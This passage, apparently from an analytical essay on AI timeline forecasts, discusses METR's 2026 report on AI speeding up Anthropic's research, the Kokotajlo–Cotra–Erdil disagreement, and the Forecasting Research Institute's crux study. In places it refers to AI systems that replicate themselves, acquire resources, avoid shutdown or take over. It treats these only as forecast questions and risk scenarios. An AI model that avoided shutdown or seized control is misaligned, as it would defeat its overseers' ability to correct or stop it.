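The low probability of the observation raises a harder problem, which is that the model may be wrong. Say that before the report we were 80 percent sure that the model was roughly right, and that the alternatives gave such a speed-up a 25 percent chance. The model gave it 3.5 percent. If we again treat the speed-up as an established fact, Bayes' rule reduces our confidence in the model to

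(0.8 × 0.035) / (0.8 × 0.035 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.36

We now place most of our belief in the alternatives, and we cannot use the filter to work out the chance of SAR under them. If that chance is 10 percent by the end of 2027, the overall chance is 37 percent. If it is 70 percent, the overall chance is 76 percent. Running the model a million times would make the 86 percent figure more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the alternatives.

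One alternative is that AI starts to help researchers earlier than the model assumes but improves no faster afterwards, in which case the surviving runs put SAR too early. Another is that automating research takes less skill than the model assumes, in which case SAR is nearer than the unfiltered runs suggested. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the parameters and the structure of their model, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

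In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much to the most important work without human help, though not impossible, because judging experiments well is only part of working alone. A second filter required AI to have been speeding up progress 1.2 times in May 2026. Adding it made the forecast later, because in runs that passed only the November filter, the speed-up had typically grown even faster between May and November.

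### How fast would the researchers have to be?

Part of the dispute is about how much AI must speed up individual researchers to double overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it must far more than double their speed. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report or see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities grow through more training compute and better software. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally supplies two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

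Software progress in turn depends on both researchers and computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old trend, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the pace of software progress, because √4 = 2. Speeding up software progress by 2 to 3 times therefore requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. After months of faster progress they have used up more of the easy ideas, so Cotra guesses that they must now work about 10 times as fast, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly consistent with her guess.

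### Tadepalli's objections

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from a similar calculation but draws a different lesson. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but came to think that people were "updating too quickly".

The most important objection for TED-AI is that automating AI research may not quickly lead to AI that matches experts at everything else. Progress elsewhere might require data that is slow to collect, and METR's report has no evidence about that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the usual answer, which is that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI and so soon reaches TED-AI. This describes how the step could happen, but people who expect a data bottleneck doubt that it would happen quickly, and a faster pace at Anthropic does not refute them.

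The report is still relevant to TED-AI despite the objection. Suppose someone thinks TED-AI requires SAR first and has a 35 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if SAR does. If the report raises their probability of SAR by then from 20 to 70 percent, their probability of TED-AI should rise from 7 to about 25 percent. Someone who agrees entirely about METR's findings but puts that 35 percent chance at 70 percent instead would end up at 49 percent, about twice as high and near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range.

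Tadepalli also argues that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but that is a different use of a company's chips. The argument relies on a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If experimental compute were at twice its trend level, software progress would be 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no help. Overall progress would then be 1.24 times as fast, assuming software supplies about two-thirds of it. If labour were also at twice its trend level, the same arithmetic gives 1.67 times, which is not far below METR's estimate. This calculation leaves out the diminishing returns that Cotra included, so the real requirement would be higher, but more compute can still replace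 a lot of the tenfold labour speed-up.

We don't know whether Anthropic increased compute in this way. Tadepalli infers that it did from incentives, because a company whose researchers become more productive with AI should give them more compute to test their ideas. This is plausible, but a company short of chips may be unable to do so. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, AI's estimated share of the acceleration falls below half once compute grows in proportion to AI's help. METR saw confidential data before guessing 80 percent and may have taken experimental compute into account.

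If a company buys more compute for experiments because AI has made its researchers faster, then AI has also caused the acceleration from that compute. Which input grew still matters for a forecast of 2027, because money and chip supply limit the growth of experimental compute, while each better model can add research labour.

Tadepalli's remaining major objection is to the staff's reports of a twelvefold speed-up, which came from informal polls that employees answered with emoji. METR treated the reports as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that, under Greenblatt's model, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 91 percent of its experimental compute than its best AI, because 7^(−0.55/0.45) is 0.09. It would also rather lose 98 percent of its researchers. That figure fits a rule in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so working seven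 times as fast is equivalent to having 49 times as many people.

OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs. The median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, both answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

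This is the best evidence in Tadepalli's reply, but the survey's baseline was an older AI model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI, so the 1.3 excludes any help that GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, GPT-5.2 would have had to make researchers more than five times as fast for the total to reach seven. The survey also covered a different company, and people may be poor judges of hypothetical trades. METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. That problem affects both OpenAI's survey and the emoji polls, but people probably exaggerate less when asked about giving up colleagues than when asked for a multiple.

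Rejecting the polls does not directly undermine the filtered model, which uses METR's estimate of overall progress, but it does create a conflict. If researchers are only about twice as fast, AI is unlikely to have made overall progress 1.7 times as fast unless experimental compute also grew or labour matters more than these formulas assume. I can't confidently choose between these explanations, but each gives some reason to put the AI-driven speed-up below 1.7.

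Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind, which many observers had written off, caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn. That would be surprising if better internal AI were already determining which company leads. But the comparison covers only released models, and Tadepalli grants that DeepMind is probably still behind on unreleased ones.

Acceleration can also have causes that neither side's formulas include. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, a new kind of AI system. That explanation doesn't require AI to have been doing the research. Progress on well-specified tasks may also overstate progress elsewhere. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times longer than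 on METR's usual tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4.

### Who moved, and who already had

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, updated only slightly. He explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

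In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

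The right size of update therefore depends on what a forecaster expected the report to contain. Someone who had already believed what the companies said could reasonably update very little, while someone with Greenblatt's expectations had reason to update much more. Copying the AI Futures Project's shift of a year or more makes sense only for people who shared its August forecast.

After these minor changes, Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. These forecasts concern different events, so they can't be ranked from cautious to bold.

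### What the two views predict for 2027

If the filtered model is right, AI's contribution to research should grow quickly in the first months of 2027, and another assessment like METR's should find progress well above twice the old rate. SAR would have a 50 percent chance of having arrived by February. If it hasn't arrived by the summer, that would count against the filtered model but hardly at all against the extrapolations that point to late 2027. The straight-line projection of research taste holds even if the pace stays at its recent level. The authors think that by the end of the year SAR will probably have arrived and TED-AI could well have too.

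If Tadepalli is right, faster progress will depend heavily on experimental compute, and researchers asked about trade-offs will still refuse to give up most of their compute or colleagues for better AI. AI might become very good at AI research in 2027 while lagging in fields where data is scarce. TED-AI would probably not arrive that year. SAR still might, because the objection about the step to TED-AI doesn't bear on when SAR arrives, but the doubts about compute and self-reported speed-ups make an early date less likely.

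TED-AI's arrival by the end of 2027 would be stronger evidence between these views than its absence. If one forecaster gives it a 50 percent chance by then and another gives it 10 percent, its arrival would favour the first by five to one, while its absence would favour the second by 1.8 to one (0.9 to 0.5). A deliberate slowdown would prevent this comparison, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume there won't be one. Asking Anthropic's researchers OpenAI's trade-off questions, and publishing how much compute they use for experiments, would test the disagreement about the present without waiting for either milestone.

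## Three forecasters in 2023: where a disagreement about dates comes from

People who read the same METR report in November 2026 drew different conclusions from it, partly because they started from different forecasts. Such forecasts can be decades apart, even among people who have studied the subject for years.

In November 2023, three forecasters discussed their forecasts in writing for three hours, in an exchange published as *AI Timelines*. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. Habryka asked each of them when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of the jobs then done fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

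### How far the forecasts overlapped

Each forecaster also drew a probability distribution. Habryka warned that the graphs were very rough, especially in the tails, but the participants also stated some of their probabilities in words. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that the milestone would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Cotra gave about a 25 percent chance of reaching it within three or four years, and about a 15 percent chance of a future at least as slow as Erdil's median scenario.

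In Forethought's essay, Ord observes that the three curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts. Stretching a lognormal curve changes its median but not its spread. A spread of 1.6 fits both of Erdil's long-range figures well, and giving all three forecasters that spread produces these probabilities:

| Chance of arrival within | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
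| 4 years | 50% | 23% | 8% |
| 13 years | 77% | 50% | 24% |
| 40 years | 92% | 76% | 50% |

Cotra's 23 percent for four years is close to the figure she gave. Her chance of waiting more than 40 years is calculated at 24 percent, which is too high. Kokotajlo didn't describe the tail of his distribution, so his column depends entirely on the assumed shape.

Erdil's median is ten times Kokotajlo's, but their forecasts overlap by 47 percent. The overlap is the sum, over every possible date, of the lower of the two probabilities, so identical forecasts would overlap by 100 percent. It is just over 70 percent for Kokotajlo and Cotra, and about the same for Cotra and Erdil. If Kokotajlo's real curve was narrower than the one used here, his overlap with the others was probably smaller. Ord thinks mixing the three forecasts is a reasonable approach. An equal mixture of these curves has a median of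 13 years and an 80 percent interval from about one year to about 140.

The forecasts overlap so much that a few years of results are only weak evidence of who was right. The milestone did not arrive in the next three years. The chance of that was 57 percent on Kokotajlo's curve and 95 percent on Erdil's, so it favours Erdil by only 1.7 to one. If the milestone arrived in the fourth year, the four years together would favour Kokotajlo by only about three to one.

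### Six possible sources of the gap

Two people who give different dates may differ about any of six things, and the discussion touched on all of them:

| Source of the gap | How it came up in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Milestone | All three answered the same question, though they understood "AGI" differently |
| Conditions | Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would not slow AI down by more than a year, while Cotra allowed for regulation and other delays in a long tail |
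| Evidence | Kokotajlo had seen OpenAI's work from the inside, and Cotra gave weight to the shortage of useful products |
| Model structure | Erdil doubted that a forecast based on computing power captured everything important |
| Parameters | Kokotajlo thought the milestone required much less computing power than Cotra did |
| Allowance for the unknown | Kokotajlo added a few years for unexpected difficulties, while the other two left room for much longer delays |

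Habryka removed most of the first source of disagreement by fixing the milestone. This mattered because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation*, people with timelines of a few years can easily double or triple their median by changing their definition of powerful AI. She distinguishes the point at which AI could keep AI research going at all without people from the later point at which losing the people would slow research less than losing the AI. But even tripling the median covers slightly less than half of a tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale.

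Different conditions probably explain little of the disagreement, since a year of slowdown is small compared with a gap of 9 or 36 years. It is harder to judge how much differences in evidence explain. Kokotajlo thought that AI engineers could make his team's research about ten times as fast, and he was reluctant to discuss in detail how algorithms might improve. But the three mostly disagreed about how to interpret the same public facts. Erdil took GPT-4's reported failures at tic-tac-toe as a sign that impressive systems would keep having bizarre gaps in their abilities. Cotra noted that the products she had pictured for 2021 had arrived in 2023. Kokotajlo accepted this, but expected AI companies to use AI in their own research long before the rest of the economy learned to use it.

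### Kokotajlo and Cotra: how much computing power?

Kokotajlo and Cotra started from the same model, which involves estimating how much computing power it would take to train AI that can do the job, treating better algorithms as reducing that amount, and projecting when a company will have enough. Both also used Tom Davidson's extension of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research itself.

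Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power required was a few orders of magnitude lower. He gave less weight to comparisons with the human brain, and he thought AI could learn long tasks mainly by training on short ones. Cotra had largely come to share the second view. But she thought AI was still much worse than people at learning new skills from a few examples, and too erratic on unusual inputs, so companies would need bigger models or more tinkering. Kokotajlo felt that they agreed qualitatively but not quantitatively.

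A modest disagreement about how much computing power a milestone requires can produce a large disagreement about dates. In 2023, companies could still scale up quickly by spending more money on chips that already existed. After a few years they would need new factories and power plants, and growth would slow. As an invented example, suppose that computing power grows tenfold every 18 months for four and a half years, and then tenfold every five years. A forecaster who thinks the milestone requires 500 times today's computing power has a median of 4 years from now. One who thinks it requires 50,000 times as much has a median of 13 years, which would be 7 if growth kept its early pace. Their medians are nine years apart, although they disagree about only one input.

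Cotra gave a 25 percent chance that the milestone would arrive while growth was still fast, and Kokotajlo thought this more likely than not. She remarked that going from 25 to 50 percent takes only about one bit of evidence, which is easy to find and hard to argue about. One observation would be enough if it were three times as likely when Kokotajlo is right as when he is wrong. A difference this small need not come from a single argument, and the forecasters did not find one in three hours of discussion.

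### Erdil: the chance that the model is wrong

Erdil said that if he fully accepted the model, his forecast would roughly match Cotra's. But he gave only a 50 percent chance that he would look back in 30 years and conclude that the model had captured all or most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he based his forecast for that case on the long waits that seem normal for technologies nobody has a concrete plan to build.

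We can check whether this accounts for his median. Cotra's figures imply about an 85 percent chance of arrival within 40 years. If Erdil's forecast was half Cotra's and half something slower, the slower half must have given arrival within 40 years a 15 percent chance:

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 50%

So doubt about the model could explain the entire 27-year gap between their medians. This explanation fits the early dates less well. Half of Cotra's 25 percent is already 12.5 percent, but Erdil gave AGI only a 6 percent chance by 2027. He may have thought AGI was harder to achieve than replacing remote workers, or he may have agreed with Cotra less than he said.

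Cotra objected that forecasts based on computing power deserved more than half the weight, because almost no others had come close to predicting when AI would become interesting. She cited the roboticist Hans Moravec as a success. Erdil was less impressed. As he understood it, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain around 2010. If that happened at Cotra's median date instead, Moravec would have underestimated the wait by a factor of about two.

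Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil replied that he was essentially giving the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition. Not fully trusting any one model is sensible in a field this uncertain. But half of Erdil's forecast then depended on a guess about what happens if the model fails, and nobody could test or correct that guess.

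The three also disagreed about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo thought the other two multiplied their timelines to allow for it, whereas he would add about three years. He argued that people underestimate how long a plan will take when they imagine its steps, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. He did double the timelines in his early scenarios, because he saw those as plans. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, two years away, and doubling that was part of the reason his median was 2027. The distinction is a good one, but trends can fail too, and his median relied on a company completing a series of steps within four years.

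### How Erdil's forecast has moved

| Stated in | Milestone | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs | 40 years, about 2063 |
| Early 2025 | Complete automation of remote jobs | 30 years, about 2055 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 20 years, about 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

In the median future Erdil described in 2023, AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year in ten. By early 2025, both were on course to happen within about three years. Erdil acknowledged that AI revenue and mathematical ability had advanced two or three times as fast as he expected. He shortened his timeline by less than that because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks was improving only about as fast as he had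 predicted.

The forecast in Erdil (2025), *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, came from a different model. Erdil estimated that AI able to do all remote work would earn around $20 trillion a year, based on what the world pays people for such work. If the chip company NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its long-run rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000, and thought the growth rate might fall by about 30 percent with each doubling of revenue. If seven doublings remain and the first takes a year, all seven take seven years at a steady growth rate, but 26 years if the rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling.

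The three forecasters' views have come closer together. Kokotajlo's median moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote in March that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together again that November and found that they agreed on more than he had expected. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Their odds differed by a factor of at least four. When they spoke in 2023, their odds for a different event, AGI by 2027, differed by a factor of about sixteen.

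Erdil said the main remaining difference was the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly by doing AI research, even with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. The same disagreement appeared in 2023, when Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in six stages and asked how each would change the chance of AGI by 2027. By the fourth stage, AI assistants had roughly doubled the productivity of AI researchers, and Kokotajlo's probability was 90 percent, Cotra's was 75 and Erdil's was 30. At the fifth stage, AI was doing practically all the research, and Erdil's rose to 95. He explained that he had taken this stage to mean AI could run the whole laboratory, and that he might hardly change his forecast if it could automate only the research.

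### Dividing a gap between two people who share a model

When two people use the same formula, we can calculate how much each input contributes to their disagreement. The August 2026 post by Lifland and colleagues has a simple formula for the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC), AI that can replace a company's software engineers. The formula has three inputs:

- u, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers today
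- d, the number of months in which the extra speed, u − 1, doubles
- T, the speed-up at which AC arrives

The number of doublings still to come is the logarithm, to base 2, of how many times larger the extra speed has to become. Multiplying by the length of a doubling gives

months to AC = d × log₂((T − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's values were u = 2, d = 5 and T = 20. The extra speed has to grow 19-fold, which is 4.25 doublings or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. (Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in November, so these values are no longer current.)

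Kokotajlo based his value for d partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The second survey followed an unusually strong model, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers. If the staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the error affects u but not d. Using their reported 4 as the present speed-up would bring AC forward to 13 months away, while using METR's lowest estimate of 1.04 would put it 44 months away. Raising T from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

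An invented second forecaster chooses u = 1.5, d = 8 and T = 40. The extra speed has to grow 78-fold, which takes about 50 months. The two forecasts differ by 29 months.

The obvious method is to start with Kokotajlo's values and change one at a time to the second forecaster's, leaving the other two unchanged. Changing u adds 5.0 months, changing d adds 12.7 and changing T adds 5.2. The total is 23 months, six less than the gap between the two forecasts, because the effect of each input depends on the others. For example, the second forecaster's lower u requires one more doubling, which takes five months at Kokotajlo's pace but eight at the second forecaster's. If we instead start from the second forecaster's values and change each back, the three effects add up to 35 months, which is more than the gap.

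Changing the inputs one after another, and leaving each change in place, always gives 29 months in total, but each input's share then depends on the order. The Shapley method, which comes from the theory of how partners should divide what they earn together, averages over every order. With three inputs there are six orders:

| Input | Months added if changed first | Months added if changed last | Average over all six orders |
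|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up today (u) | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Doubling time (d) | 12.7 | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Speed-up at AC (T) | 5.2 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Total | 22.9 | 35.2 | 29.0 |

More than half the gap comes from the doubling time, so the two forecasters might start by comparing their evidence for it.

However, the shares depend on the choice of inputs. Instead of d, each forecaster could state the speed-up a year ago and calculate the doubling time from the formula. Kokotajlo's values imply a speed-up of 1.19 a year ago, and the second forecaster's imply 1.18. They almost agree about the past, so their doubling times differ because they disagree about the present. With these inputs, the same averaging assigns 24.4 months to today's speed-up, 6.8 to T and −2.2 to the speed-up a year ago. The forecasts are the same, but the main disagreement now seems to be about how useful AI is today rather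 than the rate of growth. A decomposition of this kind should therefore use inputs that people estimate separately.

In April 2026, Lifland swapped his own inputs into Kokotajlo's model in only one order, so the shares he found for the doubling time and the required time horizon might have been different in the other order. In comments on the AI Futures Project's update, he explained why they disagreed about the required horizon. Kokotajlo thought AC could be less reliable and that its tasks were shorter, partly because the two counted work shared among many people differently. Their disagreement about this parameter is therefore partly about what the milestone requires.

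Lifland thought the biggest difference outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents would reach AC. The decomposition leaves out such adjustments. In August, Brendan Halstead's version of the full model gave a 70 percent chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. The AI Futures Project reports that he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Two people who agree on every input could therefore publish different dates because one trusts the model less.

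### When the models differ

The method fails when two forecasters use different models, because it puts one forecaster's value into the other's formula. Erdil's 2025 forecast contains no doubling time for coding speed, and Kokotajlo's formula has no variable for Erdil's $20 trillion of revenue. Someone could build a larger model that includes both and weights each, but the shares would depend on how that person combined them. Cotra and Erdil's 2023 disagreement was unusually easy to analyse because Erdil had said how much he trusted her kind of model and what he would forecast if it was right.

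Some disagreements about structure can become disagreements about a number. For example, two people who agree that software progress depends on researchers and computing power can argue about how well one substitutes for the other. Erdil, however, doubts that a single measure of "software efficiency" means much, because he thinks many important software improvements work only with very large amounts of computing power. He could not estimate the growth rate of software efficiency without accepting the assumption he disputes. He and Kokotajlo can still compare what each expects to observe, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find observations that would narrow disagreements like theirs.

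## The Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find the cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast or narrow a disagreement. Two forecasters who share a model can work out how much of the current gap between their forecasts comes from each input. A crux lets them identify which future observation to wait for, even if they don't share a model.

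Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. These are forecasts of risk rather than arrival dates, but the method of valuing a question works just as well for "AGI by 2040", and part of the disagreement turned out to be about timing.

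Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. For eight weeks they read, argued online and met in pairs, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

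The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring rather than to anything the sceptics had said. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap.

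### What a question is worth

Forecasters can value a question by the average size of the change they expect its answer to make to their forecast, ignoring direction. If they counted direction, the average expected change in a probability would always be zero. To calculate the average size, they estimate the chance of each answer, decide what the forecast would become after each, and weight the size of each change by the chance of that answer.

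As an invented example, suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 20 percent. Two questions will have answers in 2028:

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes", according to the 60 percent forecaster | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of "yes", according to the 20 percent forecaster | 50% | 20% |
| The 60 percent forecast becomes, after yes / no | 80% / 40% | 70% / 20% |
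| The 20 percent forecast becomes, after yes / no | 20% / 20% | 60% / 10% |
| Average change in the 60 percent forecast | 20 points | 16 points |
| Average change in the 20 percent forecast | 0 points | 16 points |
| Gap after yes / no (40 points now) | 60 / 20 points | 10 / 10 points |

The 60 percent forecaster would learn more from question A, but it would leave the expected gap at 40 points. Question B would cut the gap to 10 points whatever the answer, because the two already disagree about the answer and that disagreement explains most of their disagreement about AGI. A question can't be expected to bring two people closer if they give each of its answers the same probability. Each person's average future forecast equals their present one, so the average difference between them can't shrink.

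Rosenberg and colleagues measure the size of a change on a logarithmic scale, because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. If p is the present forecast, c the chance of "yes", and p₁ and p₀ the forecasts after "yes" and "no", the value of a question to one person is

c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

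They then divide this by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, the most any question could be worth to that person. Participants stated only p, c and p₁. The team calculated p₀ from the rule that the two possible forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the present one. Someone who puts the catastrophe at 20 percent, sees a 35 percent chance of "yes", and would then move to 28 percent must move to 15.7 percent after "no". That question is worth about 2 percent of the maximum.

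For a pair of people, the team compared how much the two disagreed at present with how much they could expect to disagree once they knew the answer, again on a logarithmic scale. The two may give the answer different probabilities, so the team combined these by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

### How much the best questions would settle

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 into questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. Nearly all concerned events before or around 2030.

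The most valuable of these near-term questions for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimate of the risk. It was worth 2.4 percent of the maximum to the median member. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5 percent or more in 2030, which was worth 1.2 percent. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people who already agreed with it. That result is reasonable if such people would change their minds only for good evidence, but it doesn't show what that evidence would be.

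Some events that people often argue about were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including annual US growth of 4 percent and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release. Alarming events could also be worth little because sceptics thought them unlikely. The median sceptic's forecast would rise to 1.3 percent if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, but sceptics gave this only about a 0.25 percent chance.

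The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Out of 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 had this as their best crux. These are the forecasts of the pair for whom it had the median effect, under the names the report gives them:

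| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The combined chance of a positive finding is 22 percent, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied the 5.35 percent fall on their logarithmic scale to the gap in points. By either calculation, about 95 percent of the disagreement would remain. Nearly all the expected narrowing comes from Yael worrying less if evaluators find nothing. If they find these abilities, the gap in points grows.

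The answer to the question about alignment researchers would increase disagreement by about 10 percent for the median pair. Both sides expected the answer to be "no", which would make the concerned participants more worried and leave most sceptics' views unchanged.

The exact rankings are not very reliable, because many questions changed places when the team repeatedly drew new samples of 11 from each group. People also seem to be poor judges of how they would react to an event. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37 percent if the two escalating disasters happened. After about an hour's thought, the median was 17 percent, which meant the disasters now seemed to lower the risk instead of raising it. Several concerned participants also said that particular policies would barely affect their forecasts, but later lowered their forecasts because politicians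 were paying attention to AI.

### A poor crux for risk that could help with dates

One question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The answer counts as "yes" only if a panel agrees that AI supplied the key parts of the solution.

The median concerned participant gave this a 10 percent chance and the median sceptic 20 percent, so a "yes" would favour the sceptics' forecast by two to one. Neither group expected the answer to change much. Its value was 0.3 percent of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. The same question could matter far more to a forecast of when AI will match top researchers than it did to these forecasts of risk.

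Most of the questions can stay open until about 2030 unless the event happens first. The sceptics' two most valuable questions can't be settled sooner, because they depend on what superforecasters say that year.

### Disagreement about the longer run

In a separate survey, the same participants estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being. These were the medians:

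| When at least one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100 percent because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Over a thousand years, the concerned group therefore put the chance of a bad outcome at about 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at about 30 percent. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by 2100, the ratio fell below five, but the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. Only the longer period brought the two groups close in both ratio and percentage points.

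The groups also agreed about one milestone and disagreed about another. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and long delays before powerful AI came into wide use. A forecast for the first milestone alone would not show this disagreement or the reasons for it.

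Participants also disagreed about whether powerful AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics did. The sceptics thought such arguments usually failed in practice, and wanted demonstrations.

The definition of catastrophe also drew an objection from a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. He estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he feared, because AI could seize control while the economy grew and many people survived. Earlier in the exchange, the institute had pointed out that it also asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The medians were 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the sceptics, so the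 groups still disagreed widely about a less extreme outcome.

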